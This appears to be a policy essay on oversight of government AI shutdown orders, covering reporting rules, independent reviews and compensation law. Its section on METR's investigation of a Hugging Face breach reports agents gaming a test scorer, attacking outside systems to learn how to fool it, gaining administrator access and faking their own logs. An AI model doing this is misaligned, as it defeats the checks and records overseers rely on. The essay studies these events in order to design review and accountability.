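Making an order lapse automatically when the agency fails to report it addresses a problem that recurred in India, where officials kept the benefit of orders they had failed to publish. The lapse works only if somebody can tell that the report is missing. Under a two-copy system, the agency and the company would each send the order to the clerk of the legislature, who would send the company a receipt when the agency's report arrived. If the company received no receipt within 72 hours, it could lawfully stop obeying the order.

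The company could check this without asking a court to interpret a word like "hostilities". It might still fail to send its copy. A company would have little reason to conceal an order it disliked, but it might conceal one it welcomed, such as a request to disable a feature that was losing money. The law should therefore penalise companies that do not file, and the clerk should publish a running count of orders so that journalists and customers can spot a missing one.

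A lapse rule ensures that the agency files a report, but not that the report is informative. American presidents extend national emergencies with brief annual notices, and an agency could extend an order with a standard paragraph. The clerk could refuse to issue a receipt if the report omitted any required fact, such as the end date or the number of users affected. The clerk shouldn't judge whether the facts are true, because that would turn a simple check into a second approval process during an emergency.

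The first report will also contain mistakes. OpenAI needed four days to trace the July 2026 attack to its own agents, so a 72-hour report on that incident might have named no developer or the wrong one. Officials should have to correct a report within a day of learning that it was wrong, and file a new one with every renewal. The War Powers Resolution's six-month reporting interval would be far too long for an order that lasts a week.

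A dangerous system could still be released because a report was missed when a clerk was ill or a network was down, possibly as a result of the same incident. The clerk could warn both sides 12 hours before the deadline and accept a report on paper. If the agency still filed nothing, the order could require only throttling for two days and then end. An agency that had not filed the one-page report in five days would then need a new order.

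## Independent review after an order ends

In an independent review, outsiders examine a shutdown order after it has ended. H.R. 9917 and NC12 provide only for a compliance audit and a post-mortem of the incident, so an order could end without anybody having to ask whether it was right. Reports filed while an order is in force are no substitute for a review, because the officials who gave the order write them, often before anyone knows what happened.

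### Three questions with separate answers

A reviewer has to find out what the AI system did, whether the order was justified and whether it worked. Suppose officials order a coding agent shut down because its logs suggest that it is copying itself to other servers, and investigators later find that the copies were routine backups. The order may still have been justified if a careful official would have read the logs the same way at the time. If the agent really was copying itself, but officials closed a data centre it had already left, they had a good reason for the order but it achieved nothing.

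| Question | Evidence needed | Who is best placed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system do? | Model weights, logs and tests on a copy of the system | Technical investigators |
| Was the order justified? | What officials knew or could have found out at the time, and the legal test | A judge, or an inquiry led by one |
| Did it work? | What happened afterwards, and what would probably have happened without the order | Technical investigators, with economists to estimate the costs |

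Reviewers who answer only the first question will tend to judge officials as wise or careless based on whether they guessed right.

### What makes a reviewer independent

A government can call almost any review independent, so a statute should specify who appoints the reviewers, whether they can compel evidence, when they must finish, whether they publish, and whether the government must respond to them. The table compares these points for an inquiry required by Canadian law, two American boards that investigate accidents and cyberattacks, and the outside investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face breach, described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

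| Part | Canada's emergency inquiry | US National Transportation Safety Board | US Cyber Safety Review Board | METR's investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The cabinet | The president, with Senate approval | Homeland Security | Nobody; the investigators agreed terms with OpenAI |
| Power to compel evidence | Yes, under the Inquiries Act | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline | 360 days after the emergency ends | None | None | None in law |
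| Publication | The report goes to Parliament | Yes | It published all three reviews it completed | Yes, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Duty to answer | None | The transport secretary must reply within 90 days | None | None |

None of the four has all five parts, and a weakness in one part can undermine the others. Ontario's emergency law sets a 120-day deadline for the report and requires its publication, but The Tyee's *Will We Learn If Convoy Protest Was Real Emergency* (2022) points out that the report comes from the premier, who leads the government that declared the emergency.

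### Canada's compulsory inquiry

Canada's *Emergencies Act* requires the cabinet to start an inquiry within 60 days of the end of an emergency. The inquiry must cover the circumstances that led to the declaration and the measures the cabinet took, and its report must reach Parliament within 360 days. According to Justice Canada, ministers must also explain to Parliament why they declared the emergency within seven sitting days of the declaration.

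Canada's Emergencies Act replaced the War Measures Act in 1988, and no government used it until February 2022. By then, protesters against Covid-19 restrictions had filled central Ottawa with trucks for more than two weeks, and others had blocked border crossings. On 14 February Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency. It banned some public assemblies and told banks to freeze, without a court order, the assets of people involved. Banks froze about 280 accounts. The government ended the emergency on 23 February, after police had cleared the capital.

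The cabinet appointed Paul Rouleau, an Ontario appeal judge, on 25 April, as the 60 days ran out. His commission held six weeks of public hearings that autumn and questioned more than 70 witnesses, including Trudeau. It published its report on 17 February 2023, within the deadline. Rouleau found that the government had met the Act's very high threshold. But he said he reached this conclusion reluctantly, because the facts behind it were not overwhelming and reasonable and informed people could disagree. He also criticised some of the measures, such as the freezing of accounts without a clear way for people to get them unfrozen.

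The time limits worked, but the other parts of the inquiry's independence were weaker. The cabinet that had declared the emergency also chose the commissioner, Paul Rouleau, and wrote his terms of reference, which gave a lot of attention to the protesters' funding and use of social media. Rouleau could compel witnesses and documents only because the cabinet set up his commission under the Inquiries Act. The Tyee noted that the Emergencies Act doesn't define an "inquiry", so another government might try a weaker kind.

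Despite the commission's powers, the government withheld the legal advice on what the Act's threshold meant, though it let the commission see much of what ministers had read before they decided. The head of the intelligence service testified that the protests did not amount to a security threat as defined in his agency's statute, a definition the Emergencies Act borrows. He had still advised Trudeau to declare the emergency because he understood that the Act allowed a broader interpretation, but Rouleau could not see the legal advice behind that interpretation. An AI statute should let reviewers see legal advice in confidence, since a dispute over an order may well depend on how officials understood a term like "loss of control".

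Courts then reached the opposite conclusion. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the declaration was unreasonable and beyond the government's powers. He also found that the ban on assemblies had breached freedom of expression and that the financial measures had breached the right against unreasonable searches. On 16 January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal agreed. According to the court's summary, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that a threat to national security or a national emergency existed, or that existing laws couldn't deal with the protests. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) noted that the ruling was unanimous and contrasted it with the deference that judges in common-law countries have usually shown when a government declares an emergency.

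On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals from two civil liberties groups. Western Standard's *Supreme Court to hear Carney government's Emergencies Act appeal* (2026) reports that agreeing to hear the case doesn't overturn either ruling. The docket for Supreme Court of Canada's *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) allows written arguments until May 2027 and gives no hearing date. The final decision on whether the nine-day emergency was lawful will therefore come more than five years after it ended.

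### How a judge-led inquiry and two courts could differ

Rouleau and the courts disagreed partly about the law. The definition the Act borrows requires a threat or use of serious violence against people or property for a political, religious or ideological purpose. Rouleau thought ministers could draw on a wider range of information than the intelligence service did, and that they had credible grounds to fear such violence. Mosley found that the evidence of serious violence came mainly from one blockade, at Coutts in Alberta, where police had seized weapons and made arrests under ordinary law. He also held that economic damage did not count as violence.

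Rouleau and the courts also differed on existing powers. Rouleau gave weight to the failure of police to clear Ottawa with the laws they already had. The courts wanted the government to show that the laws themselves were inadequate. A similar dispute could arise over AI if an official shut down a model because its developer had been slow to disable one capability. Reviewers could disagree about whether the milder measure had failed or had never been properly tried.

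Commissions and courts also do different jobs. A commission explains events and recommends changes, but its opinion on legality is not binding. Rouleau could therefore say that better planning by police and governments would probably have avoided the emergency, a question a court had no reason to decide. A court works mostly from written evidence and can declare a decision unlawful. The two can still help each other. In January 2023, two months after the inquiry's hearings had made a great deal of material public, the Federal Court allowed the challengers to file more evidence.

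The government's main complaint was that the first ruling relied on hindsight, an argument its lawyers made according to Western Standard's *Ottawa appeals Emergencies Act decision to Supreme Court of Canada*. Mosley had acknowledged that he had more facts and legal argument than ministers did, and wrote that he might have supported the declaration had he taken part in the decision. The appeal court answered the complaint by judging the decision on the record the government had at the time, according to CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026).

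The inquiry was still useful despite this disagreement, because it gave the public a detailed account in a year, while the courts took nearly two years to issue a first ruling. But a legislature that wants a clear verdict on an AI order should tell the inquiry to apply the same test a court would, and write that test more precisely than Canada did.

### Two American boards

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft crashes and other serious transport accidents. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department's regulators. No more than three of its five members may belong to the same political party. The board can demand documents and testimony, and it brings in manufacturers and airlines to help establish the facts but does the analysis without them.

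The board looks for causes and doesn't decide who is legally liable. Claimants can't use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so companies and crews have less reason to hide things. This approach works well for finding out what an AI system did, but much less well for judging whether an order was justified, because whoever judges that must be able to say that a minister broke the law. If one body did both jobs, the engineers it interviewed would have good reason to get legal advice and be more guarded in their answers.

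The Cyber Safety Review Board was modeled on the NTSB in name and purpose but had few of its powers. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security ran it with members from government and private companies. It could not compel evidence, so it depended on companies' cooperation. Biden's order required the board to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies broke into several federal agencies, but the department gave it a different subject. Whoever appoints a reviewer can therefore also protect themselves by choosing what it reviews.

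The Cyber Safety Review Board still did useful work. In April 2024 it reported that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into American officials' email, and called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft then tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. In January 2025, within a day of President Trump's return to office, Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. The board was investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies at the time and never finished. Democratic senators asked the department to restore it, but no body with the same job seems to have replaced it.

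An executive order had created the board, so a memo was enough to dismiss its members. The NTSB has more protection because its statute allows the president to remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But this protection may not hold. Trump dismissed one member, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown sued.

Reviving the cyber board in its old form wouldn't provide independent review under H.R. 9917, because the board would judge the orders of the Secretary whose department appointed it. Congress would need to create the reviewer by statute and place it outside the department, with its own budget.

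### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

There was no public board to investigate the Hugging Face breach, so outsiders depended on an invitation from OpenAI. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They examined the behaviour of a company's agents, not a government order, so their work is relevant only to the first of a reviewer's three questions. It is still the best evidence so far of what answering that question involves.

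According to Perez's summary, the first public account was of a single system that strayed while pursuing a good test result. But the investigators described about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, with some assigning work to others. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and most of the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

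The motive looked different too. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible by the permitted route. The agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags without breaking in. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find information about the scorer. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't switched on any check of how the flags were obtained.

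Closing the internal software store that most of the agents were using to exchange messages would have been a more useful containment measure than looking for one runaway system, which an official relying on the first account might have done.

### How access changed the findings

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts selected by OpenAI, which recorded what individual agents had done and reasoned. They asked for more and soon had about 285. On their second visit, they began tracing messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded that they were missing most of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and estimated that they had roughly 30 per cent of it. For the third visit, OpenAI provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. They could then link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their collection of transcripts.

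They learned only on that third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. At least 96 transcripts contained commands whose recorded output was fake. The examples they found were small tests, but a more skilful fake would have been harder to notice. They also found that a term they had taken for a project stage was an agent's name.

OpenAI had originally planned for two days. A report written then would have missed much of this, so strict deadlines can leave reports incomplete. An AI statute could require a short factual report within 30 days and a full one within a year, and let the reviewers publish corrections in between.

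The terms also limited what the investigators could examine:

- OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. That excluded its agents' use of similar message boards in training since May, and their break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. These didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would help.
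- The investigators couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where the text notes it, the company removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions.

METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but admit that some of their decisions in drafting the report and negotiating redactions were affected by knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. A reviewer with a legal right to enter would not face this pressure, because it would not need an invitation.

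Reviewers of AI incidents may also have to rely on AI to read the evidence. Many transcripts in this case ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the investigators had to read them with AI agents. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and sometimes described malicious acts too charitably. The investigators saw no sign that it lied but doubt that they would have noticed. A public reviewer should have at least one model from another developer check the same records.

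OpenAI published its own report on the same day, but the company had still not disclosed everything, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR wants later investigations to go further and try to trace bad behaviour to particular training runs. These investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by LawAI (2026), said that voluntary company reports had proved insufficient and that governments needed mandatory reporting with the power to investigate. One reader, commenting on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted to the forum LessWrong, wanted investigators to have the same access as the NTSB.

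Preparing records for an outside reviewer can reveal incidents that an internal search missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real systems, and reported three. While collecting records to share with METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that these contained a fourth incident, from January.

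### Why a successful containment looks unnecessary

If officials shut a system down and no disaster follows, the shutdown may have prevented one, or there may have been none to prevent. People disagreed in the same way about the year 2000 computer bug. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little failed on 1 January 2000. Sceptics pointed to countries such as Italy that had prepared less and also had few problems. Defenders of the spending replied that those countries ran much of the same software, which others had already fixed.

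People judge a precaution differently once they know the outcome. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay to guard against a flood, and 24 per cent said yes. A second group learned that the flood had happened, and 57 per cent said the city had been negligent not to pay. After an AI shutdown, the bias would usually make the precaution seem less necessary, because the reviewers would know that no catastrophe had followed.

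Counting outcomes doesn't help reviewers much when orders are rare. Suppose officials order a shutdown whenever they put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent, and their estimates are exactly right. On average, nine out of ten orders would prove unnecessary, and there would be about a 35 per cent chance that all ten did. Reviewers would need to see 29 unnecessary orders in a row before the chance of that result fell below 5 per cent.

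One remedy for hindsight bias is to split the review in two. A first panel would see only the evidence officials had when they signed the order and decide whether it justified the order. A second would see everything and decide what the system had done and whether the order had worked. News coverage would make it hard to keep the first panel completely ignorant of what happened after the order, so the split would only reduce the bias.

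Unlike people who study floods, people reviewing an AI incident may be able to run it again. If the developer has kept the system, investigators can put a copy in a sealed test environment, recreate the conditions and see how often it does something dangerous. The results wouldn't be conclusive, because the copy might behave differently if it detects the test, and nobody can recreate the whole internet. But if the copy attacked other machines in 40 out of 100 runs, few people would still call the shutdown an overreaction.

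### What officials and companies must keep

To rerun an incident, investigators need the model's weights, the program around the model, its instructions, tools and settings at the time, and permission to use them all. The research model from the July breach still exists in encrypted form, but that did not help METR. A preservation duty like the one in H.R. 9917 should therefore give reviewers the right to test what the company has preserved.

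Some officials will want to destroy a dangerous model's weights because the weights are themselves dangerous. Keeping one copy offline, controlled by a body other than the agency that gave the order, seems a reasonable compromise. It also prevents the agency from destroying the best evidence about its own decision.

Logs have to be stored where the AI system can't alter them. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the agents' message board, agents had obtained administrator access to the machines that held it. The investigators think it's unlikely that anyone altered the messages but can't rule it out. The transcripts also didn't give times for individual actions, so the team had to reconstruct those times. A company could avoid both problems by automatically sending time-stamped logs to a separate store that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes.

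People tend to forget to preserve a record of the decision itself. Within a day of giving an order, officials could deposit the evidence they relied on, their estimate of the danger and the milder measures they rejected. The clerk who receives the report on the order could keep this file sealed until the review. Without it, officials will sincerely remember being surer than they were. The statute should require everyone to keep the material until the last legal challenge ends, since in Canada that will take at least five years.

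### Whether reviews change practice

Thomas Birkland, an American political scientist, doubts that most reviews after disasters lead to learning. In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009), he argued that governments often produce "lessons learned" reports to show that somebody has done something. He took the phrase "fantasy documents" from the sociologist Lee Clarke, who had used it for emergency plans that nobody could carry out, such as plans to clean up a huge oil spill. Birkland complained that the reports' writers often work quickly, recommend what they already wanted before the disaster, and call a lesson learned when they have only written it down. Showing that an organisation has learned from an event requires evidence that it now acts differently because it studied the event.

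Some reviewers have a better record. The NTSB says that regulators and companies have adopted more than 80 per cent of its recommendations, though this figure counts easy ones along with hard ones. In 1988 the board asked for fire protection in certain aircraft cargo holds, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) refused because of the cost. In 1996 a fire in such a hold brought down a ValuJet airliner and killed all 110 people on board. The board named the FAA's inaction as one of the causes, and the FAA issued the rule in 1998, ten years after the board had asked for it.

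Public inquiries get less attention once they have reported. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, found in 2017 that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 inquiries held since 1990. Rouleau seems to have expected this, because he recommended that the Canadian government say within a year which of his 56 recommendations it accepted. It replied in March 2024, slightly late. He also wanted Parliament to stop using the intelligence service's definition of a threat in the Act, because that definition had caused much of the trouble. As of March 2026, according to Justice Canada, Parliament had last amended the Act in June 2023, before the government replied.

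Small teams seem to learn more easily. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013) and found that structured debriefs improved performance by about 20 to 25 per cent on average. Most of these teams could soon try the same task again. An agency might go years between shutdown orders, and the people who learned from one may have left before the next.

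An AI statute could make up for some of this by giving the agency 90 days to publicly accept or reject each recommendation, with reasons. A year after the review, the reviewers would simulate the same incident without telling the staff on duty which case it came from. If the staff again closed the whole data centre when revoking one password would have been enough, the agency would not have learned the lesson, even if it had told the legislature that it had.

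## Compensation for people and firms harmed by containment

A review's finding that a shutdown was unnecessary doesn't repay the people who lost money because of it. Under current American and British law, most of them would probably get nothing. H.R. 9917 offers no compensation, and NC12 would let the High Court award it only for enforcement steps.

### Who would claim

The developer whose system failed has the weakest claim to compensation, because it created the danger and was usually best placed to prevent it. A company whose model officials shut down by mistake has a much stronger claim. Such mistakes could easily happen in the first days of an incident, when nobody may know whose system caused it.

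The developer's customers did nothing wrong, but they chose the supplier and could have arranged a backup. They also have a contract, though it may not help much, because cloud and software companies typically offer credits against future bills instead of paying for lost business, and exclude events outside their control.

Firms that share a data centre or network with the dangerous system have a better claim than the developer's customers. These firms had no dealings with the developer and no way to judge the risk, and they lost service only because of where their servers were. The building's owner is in a similar position if it obeyed the order promptly.

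Members of the public may suffer the worst harm, for example if a hospital loses its records system during an operation. Claims for death or injury are morally the strongest, but it may be hard to prove that the shutdown caused the harm. Most other claims by the public would be for small losses, such as a missed appointment, and would cost more to argue in court than they are worth.

### What American courts pay for

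The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Courts have often refused to apply it in emergencies.

The leading case is *United States v. Caltex* (1952). In December 1941, the US Army blew up oil terminals in Manila as Japanese troops entered the city. The government later paid the oil companies for fuel and vehicles that the army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. Chief Justice Vinson held that the government did not have to pay for the terminals, because the army had destroyed them to keep the enemy from using them and had not taken them for its own use. Two justices dissented, arguing that the public should pay when the government sacrifices one person's property for the common good.

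The distinction between destroying and using property could matter for AI. If officials switched off a data centre, the *Caltex* precedent would weigh against the owner's claim for compensation. If they took over the same building to run programs that search for the rogue system, they would be using it, and the owner would have a much better claim.

Two other Supreme Court cases are closer to an AI shutdown because nothing was destroyed. In 1942 the government closed gold mines so that miners and equipment could go to more useful war work, and in 1958 the court held that the government didn't have to pay the owners. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's entire output, and a customer lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The court denied the customer compensation because the government had taken the steel, not the contract.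 A hospital's claim for losing access to an AI system would probably fail for the same reason.

The law on compensation is unsettled, as police cases show. In July 2020 police in McKinney, Texas, used explosives and dozens of tear gas grenades against an armed fugitive in Vicki Baker's house. Everyone agreed that the police had acted properly. A jury awarded Baker $59,656.59, but the Fifth Circuit (2023), a federal appeals court, overturned the award. It held that the Takings Clause doesn't require payment for damage that was objectively necessary in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people.

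The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Baker v. City of McKinney*. In a statement on that decision, Sotomayor (2024) wrote that the appeals courts disagree on the question and that the justices have never squarely answered it. She distinguished Baker's loss from those in older cases about fires and invading armies. A house in the path of a fire will burn anyway, so its owner loses little when firefighters pull it down, but nothing would have destroyed Baker's house if the police had stayed away. Similarly, an unrelated company in a data centre closed to contain an AI system would usually have suffered no loss without the closure.

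In May 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld the same award to Baker under the Texas Constitution, which requires compensation for property that the government damages or destroys as well as property it takes (*Baker v. City of McKinney*, 2026). But the court noted that Texas judges have sometimes excused governments from paying in a war, riot, epidemic or other great public calamity. A severe loss of control over an AI system might count as such a calamity. The Texas Constitution also doesn't bind the federal official who would give orders under H.R. 9917.

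Georgia's Supreme Court has moved in the same direction. Police aircraft flew low over a hemp farm during a drug operation and damaged the crop, according to Cook Associates' *Interdiction-Operation's Damage of Hemp Grower's Crop was Not a "Taking"*. In September 2026 the court refused to exempt all such police action from the duty to pay compensation, but Capitol Beat reported that it kept an exception for "urgent necessity".

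### The eviction ban and orders that exceed the law

The most important recent exception concerns the Covid-19 pandemic. From September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, stopped landlords from evicting tenants who hadn't paid rent. The ban lasted nearly a year, until the Supreme Court found that the CDC had almost certainly exceeded its powers.

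A group of landlords had sued for compensation in July 2021, a month before that ruling. The government argued that it owed nothing for an order its agency had no authority to make. Prost (2024) rejected this argument in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States*, writing for a majority of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most compensation claims against the federal government. The government can owe compensation for an order that officials gave in good faith within the general scope of their duties, even if the order later proves unlawful. The court also held that the landlords had a valid claim for a physical taking, because the ban had forced them to let people stay on their property.

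The part of the ruling about authority would help a company that had obeyed an unlawful AI order. The rest would help less, because an order to switch off a server doesn't force the owner to let anyone in. A court would probably treat the order as a restriction on use. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that even a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, so a claim over a three-day shutdown would have little chance. The Federal Circuit has also held that the Takings Clause doesn't cover property damaged under the police power, the government's general authority to protect the public. Even claims over eviction bans can fail. Law360's *Wash. Landlords' COVID-19 Eviction Moratorium Suit Tossed* reports that a federal judge in Seattle rejected a similar suit against Washington state and several of its cities.

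The government let its deadline for taking *Darby* to the Supreme Court pass in November 2025 (Poist, 2025, *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win*). By September 2026 the case included 2,633 claims and the two sides were still negotiating a settlement, Multifamily Dive reported. The landlords had earlier asked for $26 billion, but one of their lawyers expected about $1 billion. Five years after the eviction ban ended, the landlords had received nothing from the lawsuit, although Congress had provided $46.5 billion in rental assistance, much of it meant to reach landlords.

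### How Parliament cancelled a debt

In 1942 British forces destroyed oil installations in Burma to keep them from the advancing Japanese army. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in *Burmah Oil* in April 1964 that the government had to compensate the owners. Parliament then passed the *War Damage Act 1965*, which abolished the common-law right to compensation for property that the Crown lawfully damages or destroys during war or in expectation of it. The Act also applied to earlier damage, so the companies never collected under the ruling.

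Niall MacDermot, a Treasury minister, told the Commons that the bill restored the law as people had generally understood it and would end about 12 pending cases, according to Hansard's *War Damage Bill*. When the Lords tried to remove the retrospective part, MacDermot objected that a dozen companies could then claim full compensation when nobody else who had suffered war damage could, as Hansard (1965) records. He had a point about equal treatment, but the episode also shows that a right to compensation is insecure if a government can abolish it after learning how much it would have to pay.

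The War Damage Act 1965 covers only war. If a minister used the Crown's common-law powers to destroy servers in a peacetime AI emergency, the *Burmah Oil* ruling might still require payment. But ministers would probably act under a statute, and its wording would determine whether compensation was due. Regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act, for example, can allow officials to destroy property with or without compensation.

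Parliament had used a better method after the First World War. The Indemnity Act 1920 also cancelled legal claims over wartime measures, but it replaced them with a compensation scheme, according to a speech in Hansard's *War Damage Bill*. An AI statute could do the same, so that claimants give up uncertain lawsuits in return for a fixed payment.

### Statutes that promise payment

Part V of Canada's Emergencies Act has the broadest compensation provision. The minister must award reasonable compensation to anyone who suffers loss, injury or damage from anything done, or "purported to be done", under the Act's emergency powers. The word "purported" extends this to unlawful orders, which matters because two courts have found the 2022 declaration unlawful. Claimants must give up their right to sue the government over the same loss, and they can appeal to an assessor, who is a Federal Court judge.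 The cabinet may set a maximum payment by regulation. There seems to be no public record of an award under Part V after the 2022 emergency. The federal government set aside up to $20 million for businesses in central Ottawa, but that money was for disruption caused by the protests.

Section 706 of the US Communications Act of 1934 is closer to AI containment. It lets the president close radio stations, or have the government take them over, in a war, disaster or other national emergency. The president may do the same to wire communications, which probably include much of the internet, during a war or the threat of one. Owners are entitled to just compensation, but users of the network are not. The wording may cover only the use or control of a facility, not its closure. If an owner thinks the president's offer is too low, the government pays 75 per cent of it and the owner can sue for more.

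No president appears to have used section 706 to shut down the internet, so its promise of compensation seems untested. A similar promise did lead to payments after the First World War, when the government compensated the country's telephone and telegraph companies for the year it had run their lines, starting in August 1918.

People and firms have also received money after emergency orders without such a statute. Bank Mellat sued the British Treasury for about $1.6 billion after winning its case in 2013, and the two sides settled in 2019 on confidential terms. In November 2020 Denmark's government ordered farmers to kill all the country's mink because a mutated coronavirus was spreading among them, then admitted that it had no legal authority to include healthy herds outside the infected areas. Two months later, parliament agreed to compensate farmers and the businesses that depended on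 them with up to about 19 billion kroner, or $3 billion.

### Why the public should pay

The usual argument for compensation is fairness. In 1960 the US Supreme Court wrote that the Takings Clause is meant to stop government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens". By this reasoning, a shutdown that protects a whole country shouldn't bankrupt, say, forty companies that rent space in one building.

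The argument for compensation is strongest for firms that the AI system would never have harmed, because they lose only when officials choose to issue an order that affects them. Sceptics can argue that governments don't normally compensate people for disasters they fail to stop. If a rogue AI system had wiped a company's files, the company would have borne the loss itself, so it may seem odd to pay it because officials stepped in.

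Compensation could also discourage officials from ordering more than they need. An agency that had to pay every tenant in a building might try harder to find the one server it needed to contain. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson doubted this in *Making Government Pay* (2000), arguing that officials respond to votes and political pressure, not to the treasury's losses, so making the government pay may not change what they do. This seems right for a minister facing a national crisis, who will hardly think about a bill that taxpayers pay five years later. It is less convincing for a small agency that has to pay from its own budget.

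The best evidence for compensation concerns whether people comply and report. When governments kill farm animals to stop a disease, they pay the farmers, partly because a farmer who expects to lose everything may hide the first sick animal. In *Animal disease incidence and indemnity eradication programs* (2000), Fred Kuchler and Shannon Hamm studied American payments for sheep with scrapie, a fatal brain disease. Owners revealed more infected animals when the payment was high compared with the market price. They may have reported more honestly, but a generous payment may also have given them less reason to keep the disease out.

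Britain pays farmers for healthy poultry that it culls because of bird flu, but not for birds that are already sick or dead, so a farmer who reports early gets more money. In 2022 it began counting healthy birds at the start of a planned cull instead of at the end, so that farmers wouldn't lose money while waiting for officials.

An AI statute could copy this incentive without paying a negligent developer for its lost profits. A developer that reported a loss of control within 24 hours might pay less towards other parties' losses than one that waited a week. If a data-centre owner cut off a suspicious customer on official instructions, the statute could compensate the owner for lost rent and protect it from a lawsuit by that customer. Farms are an imperfect comparison, though, because an AI company may fear damage to its reputation much more than a few days' lost revenue.

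### The objections

Officials might hesitate to issue an order that could lead to a large bill. In *Caltex*, Vinson recalls the story that London's Lord Mayor refused to have forty wooden houses pulled down during the Great Fire of 1666 because he feared the owners would sue him, and half the city then burned. A statute can remove this fear of personal liability by making the government pay instead. An agency with a small budget could still hesitate, so the treasury could pay at first and charge the agency later only if an independent review found that the order had gone further than necessary.

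Compensation can also make developers careless, a problem economists call moral hazard. Bird flu infected more than sixty American commercial poultry farms at least twice between 2022 and the end of 2024. The Department of Agriculture then required previously infected farms to pass a biosecurity audit before it would pay them for a later outbreak. Repeat infections don't prove that the payments caused carelessness, since some farms are close to wild birds. But the audit is a sensible condition, and an AI statute could similarly deny compensation to firms that ignored basic precautions. Bystanders also need some incentive to take precautions, because a company that expects full payment for any outage has less reason to keep a backup.

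The third problem is cost. The landlords' lawyers put the industry's losses from the eviction ban at $57 billion (Casey, 2026, *Landlords want $1.5 billion bailout from federal government over lost pandemic payments*). At the $10 billion a day assumed earlier, cutting off a large country's internet for a week would cost $70 billion. Losses can also spread far beyond the people an order names. During Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic in 2001, farmers received more than £1 billion for slaughtered animals, while tourism businesses lost billions, partly because officials had closed footpaths, and got little compensation. A legislature has to decide which losses from AI containment to compensate, and some people with real losses will not qualify.

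### A claim for a three-day shutdown

Suppose officials close a data centre for three days because it hosts a dangerous agent. The Ponemon Institute, an American research firm, surveyed 63 data centres in 2016 and found that an unplanned outage cost an average of $8,851 a minute. Three days is 4,320 minutes, so the loss would be about $38 million.

This is a rough figure. The average outage in the survey lasted less than an hour and a half, and some costs, such as finding the fault, don't grow with time. Others may grow faster as an outage continues, since a shop that can survive an hour offline may lose its regular customers by the third day. The survey also measured costs to organisations that run data centres, so it may leave out much of what tenants and the public would lose in a shared building.

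The table shows how the $38 million would be divided among the claimants under different assumptions. Losses are equal within each group, and the last column caps each claimant's payment at $200,000.

| Claimants | Loss | Pay everyone in full | Pay bystanders in full | Pay bystanders up to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | $12 million | $12 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| 100 of its customers | $8 million | $8 million | $8 million | $8 million |
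| 40 unrelated firms | $14 million | $14 million | $14 million | $8 million |
| 10,000 members of the public | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Total | $38 million | $38 million | $26 million | $20 million |

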